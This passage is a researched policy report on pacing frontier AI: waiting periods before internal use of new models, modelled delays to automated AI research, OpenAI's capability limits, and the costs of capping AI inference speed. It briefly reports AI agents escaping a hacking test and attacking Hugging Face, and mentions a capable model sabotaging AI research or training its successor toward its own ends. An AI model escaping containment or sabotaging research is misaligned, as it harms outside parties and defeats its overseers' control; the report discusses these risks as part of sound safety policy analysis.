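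Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Meanwhile, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

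### Research goes on with the older model

The effect of a wait depends on how much worse the old model is, and that depends on how fast the loop is already turning. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the model doing it, and that this ability would double every T₀ days without a wait. With a wait of d days, the model doing the research is always d days behind the best one. If ability now doubles every T days, the older model is weaker by a factor of 2^(d/T), and progress slows by the same factor:

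T = T₀ × 2^(d/T)

T appears on both sides, so we have to find it by trial and error. For T₀ = 30 and d = 60, the answer is 60, because 30 × 2^(60/60) = 60.

| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | 250 days | 279 days | 296 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |

A 60-day wait slows the gradual loop by 14 per cent and halves the speed of the rapid one. The AI Futures Project, which had suggested a nine-month wait, considers this an advantage. The rule has its largest effect where self-improvement is fastest and most dangerous, and people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen should mind the rule less, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

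The formula exaggerates the effect because it leaves out people and chips. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computation for experiments. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45, where labour includes both people and AI. By this formula, a wait that made research labour 20 per cent less effective would slow progress by only about 12 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours limiting research computation.

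Successive waits can also overlap. The forum contributor annawang (2026) worked out a detailed version of the rule earlier in November in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The developer takes checkpoints (saved copies of a model at successive points in its training) and sends an auditor a short fingerprint of each one's exact weights. The clock for a checkpoint starts when the auditor receives its fingerprint. If a developer sends a fingerprint every week under a 60-day rule, it has nothing new to use for the first 60 days, but after that a slightly better model becomes available every week. The delay stays at 60 days instead of growing by 60 days with each model.

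### How much time the waits would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, ran both versions through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, which tracks two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
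|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A law that applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities" would not cover small improvements unless it set the right baseline for comparison. In annawang's version, a model falls under the rule once it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one large advance into ten small ones.

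Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are more than twice the wait, so the lag accumulates somewhat, but by far less than one full wait per generation of models. Their explanation, as with the simplified formula, is that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

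In this modelling, postponing the training run has the smallest effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, and much of what they learn will presumably go into the postponed run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was referring to Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, which can suffer even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon.

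All these figures depend on a forecast of AI research progress, and other forecasts differ by far more than the delays. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is July 2027. The forum contributor ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one assumption in that model. Some research judgement is easy to train, because experiments soon show whether an idea that worked on a small scale also works on a large one. Judging whether a test score reflects anything of real value is harder to train, and ronbodkin assumed that AI improves at this six times more slowly than the AI Futures Project assumes. This moved the date to February 2029, a shift of about 20 months, which is at least four times the longest delay in the table. The modelling is therefore better evidence for the rough size of the effect, which is weeks for the short wait and months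 for the long one, than for any particular date.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither version would gain nearly that much time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computation would gain about a year, which they say is probably still not enough. Lifland and Dean had compared the two methods in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They found caps about as good as waits or slightly better, but would ideally use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later.

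### What people can check in 14, 60 or 90 days

Even a test run produces far more text than people can read, so any useful check has to rely on samples, AI monitors and well-chosen tests.

A 14-day wait is long enough to find some problems. If an agent misbehaves in one session out of a thousand, 3,000 test sessions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and a company can run them all in parallel on the first day. Other problems take longer to appear. According to annawang, more capable models begin to show faults that short tests tend to miss, such as those that arise in swarms of agents, in long tasks or as a model accumulates memories. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for a month, 14 days of testing won't find it, however many copies run at once. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days to investigate the fault, and a 90-day wait would leave 60. For this reason,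 annawang would start with a ten-day wait and possibly raise it to 90.

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how long people take to notice and investigate a problem. OpenAI saw its first sign of trouble 11 days after the agents first got internet access. METR published its investigation on 26 August, 44 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off. On that timetable, a 14-day wait would have left three days to act and no time to understand what had happened, while 60 days would have been just long enough for the investigation. Evaluators who already work inside a company should be quicker. But the agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills, and both Anthropic's rule and annawang's allow testing during the wait, so a secure test environment has to protect everyone while people find out whether a model is dangerous.

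A fixed 14-day wait would end on schedule even if testers found something alarming on day 13 and nobody had fixed it. Amodei's legal version would let an agency lengthen the period, and a separate principle would let the government block the training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's trial relies on the company's own decision to hold back.

The rules for a waiting period also have to define which uses are barred. Anthropic bars only research aimed at improving capabilities, whereas annawang would bar all internal use except safety testing. An auditor could still release a named checkpoint early in an emergency. The stricter rule is easier to enforce because an auditor doesn't have to judge whether an engineer who asked the new model to repair shared code was doing capabilities research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make such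 judgements. It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

Waiting periods have two further benefits that the forecasts of delay do not measure. First, a model has to be capable before it can sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve its own ends, and the AI Futures Project notes that barring the newest models from research postpones the point at which one could do so. Second, if the company releases a model before its own researchers may use it, outsiders might see what the model can do before it affects the next generation. Parekh reports, however, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

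### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht (2026), writing from outside the industry in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments choose a speed that their institutions can handle. He complains that nobody has said what pacing would consist of. A waiting period is at least definite enough for others to model and criticise.

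The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström did so within two days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress ceases during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, a generous estimate that is more than double Gould and Bostock's 37 days. After the September essay, Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. He now thinks it would have been fairer to say the driver slows to 85. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

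That conclusion follows if carrying on is likely to end in disaster, but Amodei denies this and holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives little argument for this. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He also criticises Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a leading company can lead its rivals to adopt better safety practices, arguing that a company that leads in order to set an example also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes that the example works to some extent from second place.

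Lifland falls between the two sides. He welcomes the waiting period, recommends a longer one and thinks the 14-day trial is useful as practice. But he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. The modelling supports the critics' view that the measure's effect would be small, since even the measure's supporters expect a delay of months at most. The modelling cannot show whether months are enough, because that depends on how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe.

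### OpenAI's limit on ability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement signed by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. It proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement's two principles are that the limits would change over time and that companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as people's own abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

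Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's argument for a capability limit, which is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A waiting period does little to address this problem, which is that of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, because companies could still eventually build an AI of any ability. OpenAI's limit would let companies reach the permitted level as fast as they liked but not go past it.

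Limiting a model's ability requires a way to measure it, and OpenAI points to perplexity, which in its usual sense measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Regulators can use perplexity to compare two models, but it does not directly show how far either surpasses people. Downes considers the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is strongest if the companies themselves judge when the limits may rise.

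*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, raises a problem that applies to both OpenAI's second principle and Amodei's fifth, which would block models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety. Westover compares such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would probably get approval on weak arguments. With a waiting period, an auditor doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe, and only has to check a date and what the company used the model for.

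## What a speed cap costs in usefulness and in competition

A cap on thinking speed makes people wait longer for results. AI companies already sell the same models at several speeds, so their prices give some idea of how much customers will pay to avoid waiting.

### Why fast tokens cost more

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. In Epoch AI's analysis of Kimi K2.6, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs at least 0.87 milliseconds to read them. Each reading serves every conversation the rack is handling, so providers use batching, which means grouping requests together and writing one token for each per pass. With 500 users on the rack, the cost of the reading per user is a five-hundredth of what it would be for one user alone.

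Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this tradeoff. In the simplest version,

chip time per token = the larger of (time to read the weights ÷ number of users) and (time to do one user's arithmetic)

Adding users makes tokens cheaper until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. After that, more users only slow one another down.

To speed up each stream, a provider shrinks the batch or spreads the model over more chips, which then spend more of their time waiting for one another. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares batching to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow, and a very small batch to a race car. The table gives cost estimates from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* for a large cloud company that owns its chips. The estimates count both input and output tokens.

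| Tokens per second for each user | Users served at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,203 | $0.06 |
| 103 | about 167 | $0.33 |
| 141 | about 27 | $0.70 |

A stream that is 2.2 times as fast costs 12 times as much per token, so the cost rises roughly with the cube of the speed over this range.

This means an operator would lose little by giving up very fast streams. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Returning to the lower speed would slow each stream tenfold, but the same chips could then run about 300 slow streams in place of each fast one. By the research formula used earlier, with λ = 0.5, those 300 streams would get 1.7 times as much done as the fast one. The earlier estimate that a 20-fold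 cap slows research four- to sixfold assumed that a slow token takes as much computation as a fast one, so an operator whose agents run at 100 tokens per second or more would probably lose less than that.

The savings stop at low speeds because the rack's memory fills up before the rack is fully busy. By Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of about 8,500 tokens uses roughly 280 megabytes, so about 46,000 conversations fit beside the weights. At 5 tokens per second, the rack would need 80,000 to stay fully busy. A provider capped at reading speed would get 58 per cent of the rack's normal output, and each token would cost about 70 per cent more. It could avoid some of this by generating text in bursts and moving idle conversations to cheaper memory in between. Even without that, the extra hardware cost is small compared with a 20-fold increase in the user's wait.

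### What people pay for speed

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, shows what it charges for output from GPT-6.2 Astra at different speeds.

| Service | Price per million output tokens | Multiple of standard price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch jobs | $20 | 0.5 |
| Background jobs, finished within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 |
| Background jobs, finished within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
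| Fast mode | $80 | 2 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 |

From March, customers who want the fastest output will pay 12 times as much as those who accept the slowest from the same model. Anthropic lists the same standard price of $40 for *Claude Fable 5.2* and charges the same $80 for its fast mode. Anthropic cut the price of fast output from $150 per million tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 to $50 on Opus 4.8.

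Erdil estimated how much customers value speed from the speeds that providers offered in 2024, assuming that competition pushes providers to the speed that gives customers the most value for their money. The data fitted best if a token's value rose with about the cube of its speed, which would make a token delivered twice as fast worth about eight times as much. That can't be true of all customers now, because output at 2.5 times the speed would then be worth nearly 16 times as much, and nobody would turn down fast mode at double the price. A growing share of tokens goes to agents that nobody is watching, and saving a minute on those may be worth almost nothing.

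The costs are very different when a person is waiting. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour asks for a change that takes 2,000 tokens, which cost 8 cents at the standard price. At 50 tokens per second, the wait is 40 seconds. Fast mode could cut it to 16 seconds, saving 67 cents' worth of the programmer's time for another 8 cents. At 5 tokens per second, the wait is nearly seven minutes, and the extra time costs $10, more than 100 times the price of the tokens. If the programmer has something else to do meanwhile, most of that $10 is saved.

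There is little direct evidence on how much speed raises productivity. OpenAI gave impressions but no measurements when it announced Ultrafast. A manager at the trading firm Jane Street said the speed let developers work alongside the models in a more focused way. OpenAI's researchers had usually started a batch of experiments in the evening and looked at the results the next morning, and the company expected them to fit several rounds into one working day. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people with a product to sell or early access to it.

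Demand for speed is easier to see in what companies build. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode*, a sign-up page for the preview, said that capacity was limited and that the company would choose customers partly by how well their work suited the mode. Other companies have reached high speeds without specialised chips. TileRT, a program that runs a model on ordinary Nvidia chips as one continuous process instead of thousands of short ones, has reached about 500 tokens per second on an eight-chip server, according to SemiAnalysis. It serves only one request at a time, and engineers have to adapt it to each new model. Even so, the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai use it to sell fast versions of their models. Restricting only specialised chips would therefore not stop fast AI.

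### A task that takes an hour or a day

Suppose a task needs 360,000 tokens, each depending on the ones before, so running extra copies can't speed it up. The task takes one hour at 100 tokens per second and 20 hours at 5 tokens per second. Either way, the tokens cost $14.40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's standard price.

If someone starts the task at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, the fast result would be ready at 6 p.m. and the slow one at 1 p.m. on Wednesday, halfway through the working day. If they start it on a Friday afternoon, both would be ready long before Monday.

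The cap reduces usefulness more when the work takes several rounds. Suppose each run takes an hour without the cap, and a researcher spends half an hour on each result before starting the next run. The researcher can fit five runs into an eight-hour day and leave a sixth to run overnight. With the cap, each run takes 20 hours, so one started at 9:30 a.m. ends at 5:30 the next morning, and the researcher gets one run a day. The number of rounds falls to a sixth, while the agent's speed falls to a twentieth, because the capped agent keeps working while the researcher sleeps.

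### Which uses lose most

The next table applies the same two speeds to six uses. The token counts are illustrative.

| Use | Sequential tokens | At 100 tokens per second | At 5 tokens per second | Loss from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before a spoken reply | 100 | 1 second | 20 seconds | Severe |
| A change to code while the programmer waits | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | Severe |
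| Diagnosing a cyberattack in progress | 20,000 | 3 minutes | 67 minutes | Severe |
| A night's research | 360,000 | 1 hour | 20 hours | Half a working day, or nothing at a weekend |
| The longest chain of steps in a hard proof | 1 million | 2.8 hours | 2.3 days | Small, unless rivals are close |
| Translating one of 10,000 documents | 2,000 | 20 seconds | 7 minutes | Almost none |

In live conversation, a speed cap would force a model to either reason less before replying or leave an awkward silence. People read aloud at about 4 tokens per second, so a model capped at 5 could still speak at a normal pace. Epoch AI compared models on several benchmarks and found that halving the error rate typically makes a model two to six times slower. If a cap slowed a model tenfold and users still wanted answers as quickly as before, that relationship implies they would get roughly 2.4 to 10 times as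 many errors. This is only a rough indication of what a cap could do to a voice assistant, because Epoch AI's finding describes differences between models.

How much a speed cap would hurt programmers depends on how they work. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day in one month, and that the $300 a day some Apple engineers may spend would buy about five million from Claude Opus 4.7. One instance capped at 5 tokens per second writes 432,000 tokens in 24 hours, so producing Meta's figure would take three instances running day and night, and Apple's would take 12. A programmer who hands separate jobs to a dozen agents could adapt to that, but one who goes back and forth with a single agent could not. Anthropic recommends fast mode to its customers for live debugging, rapid code changes and tight deadlines, but standard speed for long autonomous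 tasks and batch jobs, even though it earns more per token from fast mode.

### Whether defenders need speed

The most serious objection to a cap is that it would weaken cyber defence, because attackers would not comply with it. A defender who needs 20,000 tokens of log analysis to understand an intrusion would wait 67 minutes under a cap of 5 tokens per second. In that time, an attacker's model running at 500 tokens per second could write two million tokens.

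*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that a small speed advantage can produce a disproportionately large win. A trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades, and a robotic hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by waiting to see the opponent's move. A simple virus can beat much cleverer opponents because it reproduces too fast for them. The essay adds that intelligence can make up for some lost speed, so a capped defender with a better model would not always lose to a faster but weaker attacker. Relying on that would be risky for a hospital or an electricity grid.

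Much defensive work doesn't need a fast model, however. Finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them can be split among many copies, so a capped model could still do it. Speed matters once an attack is under way, and a cap could exempt responses to attacks as it would exempt monitors. Companies already select customers for this kind of work. OpenAI sells a model called GPT-6 Cyber under the label "Trusted Access", and its Ultrafast page lists security response among the intended uses. One risk of the exemption is that an attacker who stole a vetted defender's account would have the fastest model available.

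### What a company or country loses by capping alone

GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Claude Fable 5.2, both at standard speed and in fast mode. If either company capped its model at reading speed, it would be selling a much slower product than its rival at the same price. OpenAI gives customers 40 per cent off for letting a job take up to eight hours and half off for batch jobs, which suggests how far it might have to cut its price. Those customers choose to wait, but people who need answers quickly would want a larger discount or would leave.

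A company would lose much less under a milder cap. If it limited every stream to 100 tokens per second, it could keep its standard service unchanged and lose only the revenue from faster ones. It would also use its chips more efficiently, which is valuable while chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. An uncapped rival that is short of chips could not take on many new customers. But this cap would hardly change what happens during an incident, because most agents already run more slowly than that.

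A company could cap only its internal agents without losing customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, so such a cap might have helped in that case. But it would slow the company's own research in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Countries have more room to slow down. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped improving its models, China would take about a year to catch up. Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, so they would slow down as well. A speed cap would use up the lead more slowly than a halt. If it slowed American research by the full four- to sixfold, the gap would close at three quarters to five sixths of the rate under a halt, so China would catch up in 14 to 16 months. This assumes that Chinese progress would be the same in both cases, and China could take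 longer because the cap would not slow experiments. The government could also lift the cap within a day if China came close, but it could not recover lost training time nearly as quickly.

### Open-weight models

Users could also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run as fast as their hardware allows. Kimi K2.6, the best open model in May 2026, was about level with GPT-5, released nine months earlier, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Digital Today reported that Cerebras's chips ran the Kimi model 23 times as fast as the median service. With a 10,000-token input, Cerebras finished a 500-token answer in 5.6 seconds, while the developer's own service took 163.7 seconds.

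At Cerebras's speed of 981 tokens per second, the 360,000-token task takes about six minutes. A user could choose between waiting 20 hours for the best model and six minutes for one some months behind. The better model is probably worth the wait for a mathematical proof that the older one can't find. Most people would choose the faster model for a trading system or a voice assistant.

A speed cap reduces what an AI can do mainly on tasks with a deadline, so users with deadlines are the most likely to leave. A company that capped its own services would make its model safer on those tasks but would send the demand to a competitor's model.

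Most of that demand would go to companies that host open models, because running one privately is expensive without other users to share each batch. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing (2026)* describes a test in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, and notes that costs fall even more steeply at lower loads. A government could impose the cap on hosting companies in its own territory, but customers could use a host abroad. A limit inside the chips, as in Aguirre's plan, would cover foreign hosts too if the countries that make the chips required it.

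### Whether agreed limits would hold

If every provider observed the same cap, none would lose customers to a faster rival. All users would still wait longer for results, but only defenders would lose a contest because of the slower service, and an exemption could cover them. Providers that agreed among themselves to sell a slower product might break competition law, so a government would probably have to set the cap.

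Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a general argument for such limits. He works at Anthropic but gives his own views. He thinks that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development considerably, and that people should at least build the means to do so in case they find strong evidence that they need it. Speed limits suit this purpose because a provider can impose one on its servers without new hardware, see how much it reduces usefulness and competitiveness, and remove it.

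A cap on public services is also unusually easy to check. Anyone can buy access to a model and time it, as Artificial Analysis already does for most commercial models. An agreement limiting public services to 100 tokens per second would need hardly any inspectors. A company that broke it openly would be caught within days, though one that offered faster service privately to selected customers would take longer to catch.

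Outsiders cannot measure how fast AI agents run inside a company or a government. This is the sceptics' strongest argument, because these agents do AI research and would do military work, where being faster than a rival matters most. Carlsmith himself doubts that countries which distrust each other would refrain from racing in ways an agreement could not detect. He also notes that restraint is harder to maintain as algorithms improve, because any computing power that escapes the agreement becomes more useful. For speed limits, this means that a small hidden cluster could run a fast team of agents that would once have needed a large one.

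The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about international agreements. It thinks they could gain years and potentially decades if the parties can verify them and keep them stable, compared with at most about a year for American action alone. It warns that if an agreement collapsed, the computing power held back under it could cause very fast progress. A speed cap would leave a similar reserve, because the chips would stay in place. If the cap ended, a company could return every agent from 5 tokens per second to 100 the same day, while its overseers were still used to the slower pace.
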